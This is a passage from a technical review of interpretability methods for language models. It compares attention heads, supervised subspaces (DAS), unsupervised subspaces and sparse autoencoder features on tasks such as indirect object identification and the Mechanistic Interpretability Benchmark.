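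Marks replied that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of understandable concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even with a perfect SAE, he argued, a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He considers it fairer to let people use the features' labels to decide which features a classifier may rely on, as in SHIFT. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, answered that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the change of direction. He also thought such a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

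Marks is right that the sparse probes are weak evidence about whether the features belong to the model. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the exact distinction it has to make, and the model may have no single feature for what the datasets' creators regarded as harmful. However, the team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features. On new data, these scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, compared with about 0.002 lower on familiar data. Sparsity in the probe can't explain that loss, so the activations contained information about harmful intent that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

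## Do the three views agree when applied to the same behaviour?

The dispute over probes for harmful requests was hard to settle because nobody knows whether Gemma represents harmful intent as a single concept. Researchers know much more about how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit of attention heads shows roughly what information the model uses and where, so researchers can check whether SAE features and subspaces pick out the same information in the same places.

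The three views largely agree when applied to the same behaviour. They differ more over how many units represent a variable, and in one well-studied case SAEs almost entirely missed a variable that affects the answer. On other tasks, DAS usually locates variables better than SAE features do, partly because DAS is trained on the task and SAEs normally aren't.

### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used labels to build a dictionary for IOI and then judged SAEs against it. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. They assumed that a head's output is roughly its average over all prompts, $\bar a$, plus one vector for each attribute:

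$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

To get the vector for "the answer is Mary", they averaged the head's output over all prompts with that answer and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid \text{answer}=\text{Mary}\right] - \bar a$$

Suppose the output has two dimensions and averages (1, 1) overall, (3, 1) when the answer is "Mary" and (0, 1) when it is "John". Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (2, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John", so changing the answer from "John" to "Mary" means adding (3, 0). This works because the three attributes vary independently in the dataset, so the other two average out. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the vectors by regression.

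The method combines all three views. Earlier work on heads supplied the locations and the attributes, and the labels serve the same purpose as in DAS. The result has the form of an SAE reconstruction with three active features, except that each feature has a fixed strength.

Makelov and colleagues ran three tests on groups of heads that share a role in the circuit:

- **Approximation.** They replaced the heads' outputs with the reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference survived. They also removed the reconstructions, to see whether performance fell as far as it does when the heads output only their averages.
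- **Control.** They edited one attribute, for example by subtracting the vector for "John" and adding the one for "Mary". They then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it does when the heads' real outputs from the altered prompt are patched in.
- **Interpretability.** They compared the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts that have some property, such as "the answer is Mary". The F1 score combines the share of active prompts that have the property with the share of prompts with the property on which the feature is active.

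In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report that the labelled dictionary's edits to the answer and the order matched the real patch more than 80 per cent of the time. The test is less informative about the repeated name, because the model often gave the matching prediction without any edit.

### How close SAEs come

Several SAE features may together represent one name. So for each edit, Makelov and colleagues searched for up to $k$ features to remove or add that would bring the activation closest to the one from the altered prompt. They also measured how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed. Without this second measurement, an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 features, could pass the test by swapping a single feature, even though that swap replaces the whole reconstruction.

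The first version tested only the standard SAE design, trained either on IOI sentences or on general web text, and concluded that SAEs gave less control than the labelled dictionary. The SAEs trained on IOI sentences could edit the order and, to a small extent, the answer, though this required changing more features. Edits using the SAEs trained on web text often required changing 32 or more features, and some removed nearly the whole activation. The web-text SAEs gave about as much control as SAEs trained on IOI sentences with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values.

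Makelov and colleagues revised this conclusion in the 2025 version, after adding gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and TopK SAEs. With two features per edit, both designs came close to the labelled dictionary, especially TopK. The original shortfall was therefore partly due to the standard SAE design.

The newer SAEs had an advantage, though, because Makelov and colleagues trained them on IOI sentences and set the TopK SAEs to three active features, the number of attributes in the labelled dictionary. Someone exploring an unfamiliar behaviour would not know that number. A smaller experiment used TopK SAEs trained on general data, in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The prompts said that a child loved some animal and some sport, and ended "really loved both". Changing up to eight features did not reproduce the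 full effect of the labelled ones. The different training data may explain the gap, although the model and the task also differed.

Some variables are easier to edit. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a later year. Exchanging two features in a standard SAE trained on this task could change the starting year. The model's prediction then matched the result of the real patch 90 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without an edit.

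The feature view and the object view also agreed about what the heads in the IOI circuit do. Even the SAEs trained on web text had features with high F1 scores on IOI prompts, and for every head these features fitted the role Wang and colleagues had given it. The two views are not fully independent here, because Makelov and colleagues took the candidate labels largely from the circuit's variables. But an SAE trained on web text could easily have had no features that matched those labels.

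### Occlusion and over-splitting

The views disagree most clearly about the queries of head 10.0, a Name Mover. At the last token, these queries contain both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on these queries, using 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty, and counted the names for which some feature had an F1 score of at least 0.5. In the best setting, the SAE had such a feature for 85 per cent of the answer names but only 10 per cent of the repeated names.

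Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion, meaning that a stronger concept hides a weaker one that also matters. The labelled vectors for answer names are slightly longer than those for repeated names. To test whether length was responsible, they subtracted part of the answer vectors from the activations and retrained the SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more features for repeated names appeared. They saw a similar pattern in a toy model with random vectors of matching lengths.

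This is a natural result of a training loss that ignores a direction's effect on the output. Training on unrelated text cannot be the cause, because these SAEs were trained only on IOI sentences. The ablations contradict the conclusion a reader would draw from the dictionary alone, that head 10.0 looks for the answer and largely ignores the repeated name.

In the same queries, SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. Order has only two values, so two features would be enough, but the SAEs regularly used ten or more. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts that shared an order but nothing else obvious, and the sets barely overlapped. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. SAEs trained with different seeds or on different sentences produced features that were more alike than chance would predict, so the over-splitting was not just an accident of training.

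A toy model suggests why this happens. Suppose activations form two round clouds, one for each order. An ideal SAE would have one feature for each cloud. Makelov and colleagues show that an SAE with enough randomly placed features can reach a lower loss than this ideal one, because the extra features also capture variation within the clouds. This holds for any strength of sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. Minimising the loss can therefore favour a dictionary that hides a simple variable.

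*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a related argument for concepts that need more than one dimension. If an SAE can activate fewer features at once than the concept has dimensions, it has to split the concept across many features to reconstruct it accurately. For example, the concept might be a set of points on a circle, with only one feature active at a time. With four evenly spaced feature directions, the worst-placed point is 45 degrees from the nearest direction, and the reconstruction loses half of that point's squared length. With twelve directions, the angle falls to 15 degrees and the loss to about 7 per cent.

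Over-splitting need not contradict the subspace view, because ten features could together carry the same information as one direction. DAS found a single direction for the same variable in the residual stream after layer 8. Makelov and colleagues also note that a two-valued attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations. But over-splitting does mean that the variable cannot be read from any one of those features.

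### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The IOI findings cover one task in one small model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods across several tasks and four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's two tracks and reports the results of a public competition based on it.

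In the circuit track, an entry ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of nine sizes, containing from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model, and computes the faithfulness $f$ of each, where 1 means a match with the full model. Two scores summarise the results over circuit size $k$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

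CPR measures how well a circuit does the task. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do. CMD measures how far a circuit is from matching the model, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a random ranking had a CMD of 0.75 and the best entries reached 0.02. Different methods led on the two scores, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. This track compares circuit-finding methods with one another, so it doesn't show whether heads, subspaces and SAE features agree.

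The causal-variable track compares the subspace and feature views. Each entry supplies a reversible transformation of an activation, for example into rotated coordinates or SAE features, and identifies which of the new units carry a given variable. The benchmark scores the chosen units by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For SAEs, desiderata-based masking uses labelled pairs of inputs to choose which existing features to swap. The benchmark also applies this masking to the activation's ordinary coordinates, under the name "neurons".

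The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two variables come from RAVEL, a set of questions about cities. A method has to change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing the others. The position variable comes from multiple-choice questions about colours.

| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on SAE features | Whole activation |
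|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma-2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
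| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |

The benchmark's developers concluded that supervised methods find better units and that SAE features are no better than neurons. The figures in Arad and colleagues' report support both claims, with one exception. DAS has the highest average of these four methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of variable and model that have an SAE score. The exception is the carried digit in Gemma, where no method does well. SAE features have a lower average than neurons in all 12 combinations. At the best layer, they score higher than neurons in three, by one point each.

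Neurons score surprisingly well, given that a single coordinate of the residual stream need not represent anything. This is weak evidence that individual coordinates are meaningful units, because the mask can select many coordinates at once, and together they may cover most of the relevant subspace.

### Is it fair to compare DAS with SAEs?

DAS has an advantage because it adjusts its directions to change the output in the way the benchmark measures. An SAE learns its directions without using the task, and the labels only help to choose among them. A higher score for DAS therefore doesn't show that its direction is a more natural part of the model. The direction could even act through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

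The comparison with neurons is fairer, because neither the neurons nor the SAE features were fitted to the task, and the same masking method selected from both. The SAE features still did worse. *PLOT* (2026) reports a similar gap on the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2 2B, where a mask on SAE features scored 75.6 per cent and a mask on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, scored 85.7 per cent. Full DAS was the most accurate method. Other SAEs might do better than the ones tested.

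Other units learned without labels have done better. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre $\mu_k$ and a ten-dimensional subspace $W_k$ for variation around it:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

Training fits the regions to 100 million activations and uses no task labels. On RAVEL and the multiple-choice task, these units located variables better than SAE features did. They also beat the mask on neurons in five of eight cases and were often competitive with DAS. So the lack of labels during training can't fully explain the SAEs' weak results. Part of the problem may be the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction with the same meaning everywhere.

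DAS may depend less on correct answers than on someone naming the variable. Muratore and Mathis tested their method on MIB, and it performed about as well without curated pairs or correct answers as supervised alignment did with the same amount of data and training. The researcher still had to say which variable to look for. An SAE gets no such guidance, and it gets no credit for representing a real variable that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

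The top of the leaderboard has also changed, though nobody entered a new SAE method. One team extended DAS with nonlinear functions and raised the average IIA for the country variable in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, because a flexible nonlinear function could fit almost any algorithm. A simpler version with less freedom did about as well, which is mildly reassuring.

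The results may also depend on how researchers combine SAE features. *MAxBench* (2026) compares two methods, one that draws samples along one selected feature at a time and one that treats the 16 top-scoring features as the basis of a single subspace. If a concept is spread over several features, testing them one at a time could understate what the SAE has captured.

SAE features can also help to explain where a DAS hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separated the inputs on which a proposed algorithm matched GPT-2 Small perfectly from the rest. A simple classifier could then tell the two groups apart with high accuracy using only a sparse set of SAE features. In this case, SAE features help to define which inputs a claim about a subspace is true for.

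### Subspaces found without labels

The comparison is fairer when the subspaces are also found without labels, as in Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn's *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), splits the whole residual stream at a layer into orthogonal subspaces.

Some properties exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". Huang and Hahn expect a model to represent such alternatives in one subspace and independent properties in separate ones. For example, in a three-dimensional activation space, one group of three alternatives might lie in the horizontal plane and another group of two along the vertical axis. Each activation is a sum of one member from each group, at varying strengths. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three lines,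 so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a plane formed by one horizontal axis and the vertical one, they spread out and the neighbours are further away.

NDM therefore learns a rotation $R$ that minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each subspace:

$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n} \text{dist}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right)$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation $n$ that lies in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. Training starts with many small subspaces of equal size. The method merges any two that share too much information and stops when no such pair remains. In a toy model with 40 features in two groups, NDM recovered both groups' subspaces almost perfectly.

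Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had found to test whether the subspaces match variables that GPT-2 Small uses. They changed one piece of information in the input, patched one subspace at a time, and recorded the effects. If a single subspace holds the information, it should account for most of the total effect. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and 0.9 if one of ten has all of it. Based on examples, they judged values above 0.6 satisfactory.

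| Information patched | NDM | Clustered SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The repeated name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

For comparison, random subspaces scored between 0.32 and 0.39. So NDM concentrated four of the five pieces of information well, though none of them was specified in advance. This is good evidence that the variables heads pass to one another in these circuits tend to occupy separate parts of the stream.

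The paper's headline averages, 0.71 for NDM and 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features, make the comparison look clearer than it is. They combine the raw effects in the table with two other measures, the effects divided by each subspace's dimension and the effects divided by its variance. On the raw effects alone, the averages are 0.69 and 0.68, so NDM's lead comes mostly from the other two measures. Dividing by dimension gives 0.71 for NDM and 0.42 for the SAE clusters, which suggests that the clusters often held the information in a larger subspace. This is an advantage for NDM, since a smaller subspace locates a variable more precisely. However, Huang and Hahn reported NDM with its best settings, while the clusters had to use the subspace sizes that NDM had found.

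They also searched for other inputs with similar activations in the same subspace, to find out what each subspace encodes. In one layer, separate subspaces encoded the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Each subspace kept its general meaning across inputs, like a variable, whereas an SAE feature is more like one value of a variable. On this reading, a subspace for the previous token and an SAE feature for "the previous token is 'under'" describe the same thing at different levels.

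The method also works on somewhat larger models, where there is no detailed circuit to check it against. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked which field his prize was in. The model can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics". Across such prompts, it copied about 60 per cent of the time. When they patched in one 256-dimensional subspace from prompts about an invented person, about whom the model had nothing to recall, it copied every time. Patching to disrupt only copying had no effect in that subspace, but it did in a different subspace, with 64 dimensions.

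NDM's smallest subspaces have 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a variable that needs only one or two. Some of its smaller subspaces also had no clear meaning. NDM assumes that meaningful subspaces are at right angles to each other, which isn't necessarily true in a model.

### Where the views agreed and where they clashed

| Comparison | Outcome | Was it fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Roles of IOI heads and the SAE features found in them | Agreed | Partly; the candidate labels came largely from the circuit |
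| Labelled dictionary and TopK SAEs, control on IOI | Largely agreed | Partly; the SAEs trained on IOI sentences with a suitable number of active features |
| Order of the names: one variable or ten or more SAE features | Differed in detail | Yes for the same activations, although the SAEs had no labels |
| The repeated name in head 10.0's queries | Contradiction, if a missing feature means missing information | Yes; the SAEs trained on the task and the name had a measurable effect |
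| DAS and SAE features on MIB | DAS scored higher in 11 of 12 cases; no direct contradiction | No; DAS learned its directions from task labels |
| Neurons and SAE features on MIB | Neurons had higher averages in all 12 cases; no direct contradiction | Mostly; the same method selected units from both |
| NDM subspaces and known circuits | Agreed on four of five pieces of information | Partly; the reported settings were the best-scoring ones |
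| NDM subspaces and clustered SAE features | Differed in detail: similar concentration, but NDM's subspaces were more compact | Partly; neither used labels, but the clusters had to use NDM's sizes |

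## How can a finding be rewritten in the units of another view?

Researchers could test unlabelled subspaces against the IOI circuit only because others had already traced that circuit. More often, a researcher has a finding in only one view, such as a direction found by DAS, and wants to know which heads or SAE features it involves. The researcher can get part of the answer from the model's weights, which determine what each head can write and which directions it compares when computing attention.

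Each conversion loses some information and rarely matches one unit to exactly one other. Several heads can write along the same direction, one head can write many features, and an SAE can use many features to cover one small subspace.

### Where a head can write

A head in GPT-2 Small can write into a 64-dimensional space, the column space of its output matrix $W_O$, which contains every weighted sum of the matrix's columns. The head cannot produce a direction outside this space.

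To compare a head with a DAS direction, we can calculate how much of the direction lies in the head's column space. Suppose the stream has only four dimensions, the head can write only along the first two axes, and DAS found the direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)$. The part of $v$ that the head can write is $(0.6, 0, 0, 0)$. Its squared length is 0.36, and the squared length of $v$ is 1, so 36 per cent of the direction lies in the head's space. In general, if the columns of $U$ are at right angles, have length 1 and span the head's space,

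$$\text{overlap} = \|U^\top v\|^2$$

The 36 per cent means little without a baseline, such as the average for a random direction. In this four-dimensional example, a random direction has on average half its squared length in the head's space, so 36 per cent is below average. In GPT-2 Small the average would be 64/768, or about 8 per cent, and 36 per cent would be more than four times that.

The calculation doesn't measure how strongly the head writes along each direction, or whether it writes there at all on the inputs in question. A researcher has to run the model and measure the head's output along $v$, as Makelov and colleagues did when they traced the position signal to the S-Inhibition Heads. A high overlap also doesn't single out one head. The 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions in total but write to a stream with only 768, so their output spaces must overlap heavily.

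Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, extend the calculation to two subspaces, so that they can compare what one head writes with what a later head reads. They find the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them, then the next pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The score is the sum of the squared cosines:

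$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles score 1. Two identical head subspaces would score 64, and two random ones about 5.3.

This score recovers several links that researchers had found by patching, using only the weights of GPT-2 Small. S-Inhibition Head 8.10 writes largely where the query weights of Name Mover Head 9.6 read, and Previous Token Heads write where the key weights of Induction Heads read. The score worked less well for the value weights, which determine what a head copies. Only one of the 20 highest-scoring links of that kind joined two heads with known roles. A clear link in the weights shows only that one head could influence another, so patching is still necessary to show that it does on a given sentence.

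### Splitting a head into singular vectors

A head's full output space treats all 64 dimensions alike. Singular value decomposition (SVD) instead breaks a matrix into separate pairs of directions, each with its own strength. For the QK matrix, which sets where the head attends,

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \left(x_i^\top u_k\right)\left(v_k^\top x_j\right)$$

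The directions $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each pair adds to the attention score its singular value $\sigma_k$, multiplied by the component along $u_k$ of the vector at the attending position and the component along $v_k$ of the vector at the attended position. If $\sigma_k = 3$ and those components are 2 and 1, the pair adds 6. The same decomposition of the OV matrix gives pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to.

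Every matrix has singular vectors, so those of an attention head need not mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella investigated when the singular vectors of the QK matrix match the features that the head responds to, in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). They first trained a toy model with one head that had to store 20 features in ten dimensions. The head had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the attending position and another at the attended position. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along those two features.

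They also proved when this should happen. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can occur at the attending position, and let $x_1$ be the one the head looks for. Training then gives a matrix with a single pair of singular vectors, and the first satisfies

$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1$$

with the same formula for the other side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. If some directions are crowded, the inverse tilts $u_1$ away from them, but the match stays close as long as the features do not overlap too much. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven the features in GPT-2 are. When they made the toy model's features nearly as uneven as the worst layer, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

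Matching several features at once is harder because singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so the features must be too. In a larger toy model with 20 pairs of features to detect, training did move those features to right angles, because overlapping features are harder to reconstruct. But the main results apply to heads with no more features of interest than dimensions. When there were more features than dimensions, some had to share singular vectors, and this could well be the case for a head in a real language model.

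The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If each feature matches one singular vector and a token pair contains only a few relevant features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention. For heads from the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, they decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. This difference became concentrated in fewer terms as training went on. The concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and left the singular values unchanged, so a few large singular values can't explain it.

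They also report that one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full score. This is weaker evidence, because terms can be negative. For example, if the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −2, the first term alone exceeds the total of 1.

Results on general text are less encouraging. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from learned pairs of one query direction and one key direction. They struggled to match the patterns unless the number of active pairs approached the dimension of the head, and they suspect that single directions are the wrong unit. The two results are compatible if a head needs few directions for IOI and many for its other tasks. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* allows for larger units. It splits the space shared by queries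 and keys into low-dimensional subspaces, and finds ones for categories of meaning and for "binding", which links items that belong together.

### Crediting SAE features to heads

Singular vectors come without labels. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* instead describes heads by the features they output on real text. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the twelve heads produce 64 numbers each before $W_O$ maps them into the stream. The study joins these into one vector of 768 numbers and trains an SAE on it. Every decoder direction $d_i$ then consists of twelve slices, one for each head, and the length of a slice determines how much credit its head gets for the feature:

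$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j} \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If only two slices are non-zero, with lengths 0.8 and 0.6, their heads get 57 and 43 per cent of the credit.

Ranking features by this credit gives a list for each head. These lists helped explain why GPT-2 Small has induction heads that look redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but many of 5.1's top features were active only when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as in "A B C" followed later by "A B".

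The researchers had inferred this difference between the heads from SAE features, and they then confirmed it with two experiments that did not use the SAE. On sequences of random tokens, head 5.1 gave the predicted token less than 0.3 of its attention when one token matched and more than 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 already gave it 0.7 with one match. The researchers also took longer matches from real text and changed one token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

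The same method suggested that the position signal in IOI is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". Wang and colleagues had suspected that it was mostly the distance between the name's two occurrences. Ablating layer 5 SAE features one at a time turned up three that clearly affected the model's answer, and these responded to repeated names that had earlier come just before or just after "and".

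To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name. They took the replacements from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured relative to setting those outputs to zero. When the replacement sentences differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and", it kept 43 per cent. Distance can't be the main signal, since the first set of replacements changed it and had little effect. The model may have kept 43 per cent in the second test because it also uses other cues, or because it treats "alongside" partly like "and".

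The head credits are a simplification because they come from the decoder and are the same for every prompt, while the heads' real contributions vary. As Jermyn and colleagues point out, features of this kind have no fixed assignment to heads. To see which heads activated the feature on a given prompt, a researcher can split the encoder's weighted sum into one part per head. Neither calculation explains why a head attended where it did.

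### Why frozen attention leaves a gap

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, ran into the same problem with attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. To make the influences additive, they froze every attention weight at its value on that prompt.

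A head adds $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ from position $j$ to position $i$. If the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is held constant, this contribution is linear in $x_j$, so the graph can divide it among the features at $j$. The vector at the attending position, $x_i$, affects the contribution only through $A_{ij}$, so a graph that freezes $A_{ij}$ omits the effect of the features at $i$ on where the head attends.

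For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Suppose the second "Aunt" raises some head's attention to "Sally" from 0.1 to 0.8. The frozen graph holds the attention at 0.8 and credits the whole contribution to the features on "Sally". It shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but left out how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graphs are nearly useless in such cases.

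### Query features and key features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. The attention score multiplies the vectors at two positions, so if each vector is a sum of SAE features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

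Each term shown pairs a feature at the attending position (the query side) with one at the attended position (the key side). The exact sum also has terms for the SAE's offset and reconstruction error.

They also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, head $h$ contributes

$$f_s\, f_t \left(d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\right) A^{h}$$

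where $A^h$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. They used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. Across many layers, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to attend partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the "Sally" token, but only where these heads calculate their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. This result supports a claim about features and heads together, which could not have been reached by studying either unit alone. But the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many when they stopped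 the other heads from compensating by changing their attention.

The method explains scores better than it explains attention. How much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of all positions, so it may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can see the negative terms that lower scores, but have to look for the important ones by hand.

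Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for query and key features without using any prompts. They pass each decoder direction through the query and key weights of every head $h$ in the next layer (leaving out a normalisation step):

$$q_i = W_Q^{h}\, d_i, \qquad k_j = W_K^{h}\, d_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

They then calculate attention as if each feature in the dictionary were a token. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention goes to ten other features. It counts as a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25 per cent of their attention.

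A real token has many features active at once, so these definitions describe an artificial situation. Liu and Deng therefore tested the features they had identified in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. They ablated each feature on the prompt that activated it most and compared the effect with that of ablating other features active at the same position. Ablating a query specialist changed its head's attention more than ablating the comparison feature did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the range was 88 to 98 per cent. This is good evidence that features identified from the weights influence attention, at least when they are strongly active.

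In the Gemma models, features that promote a coherent set of output words tended to take less part in attention than other features. A feature that mainly directs attention may have no obvious word associated with it, so an ordinary label, based on the text that activates the feature, could easily miss that role.

Some of these relationships are simple enough to write as rules. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 Small and described each output feature by the pairs of input features that activate it. One first-layer feature is mostly active at "then" when "If" came earlier. About 100 such rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since a rule only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from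 randomly chosen text on which it was inactive. They also found rules in which an earlier word suppresses a feature, which would be hard to discover by reading only the passages that activate it.

### Features spread over several heads

If every feature belonged to one head, a list could match the credit given to features with the credit given to heads. Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features belong to single heads by using multitoken transcoders, which learn to imitate an attention layer. Each transcoder feature has a source token, a destination token and its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. For example, a feature could use 70 per cent of one head's pattern and 30 per cent of another's.

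Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on a layer of an 18-layer model, then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to approximate the layer equally well. Its features also looked worse and more often connected unrelated tokens. Both results suggest that the model spreads single features over several heads, which the researchers call attention superposition.

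Features may also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy. They describe all this as early work, and a more compact description doesn't prove that the heads function as a unit in the model. Still, the result makes ranking heads by their share of a feature look safer than assigning each feature to its top head.

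A single head can likewise combine unrelated features. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. They found that it does three things: it connects newlines, it connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and it connects the parts of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed three distinct clusters, so these are separate behaviours rather than one that looks different on different text.

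Another head they studied helps answer multiple-choice questions. Its key weights map the feature for "correct answer" close to several other features for relevant content, even though these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. As a result, features that an SAE separates are nearly interchangeable for this head.

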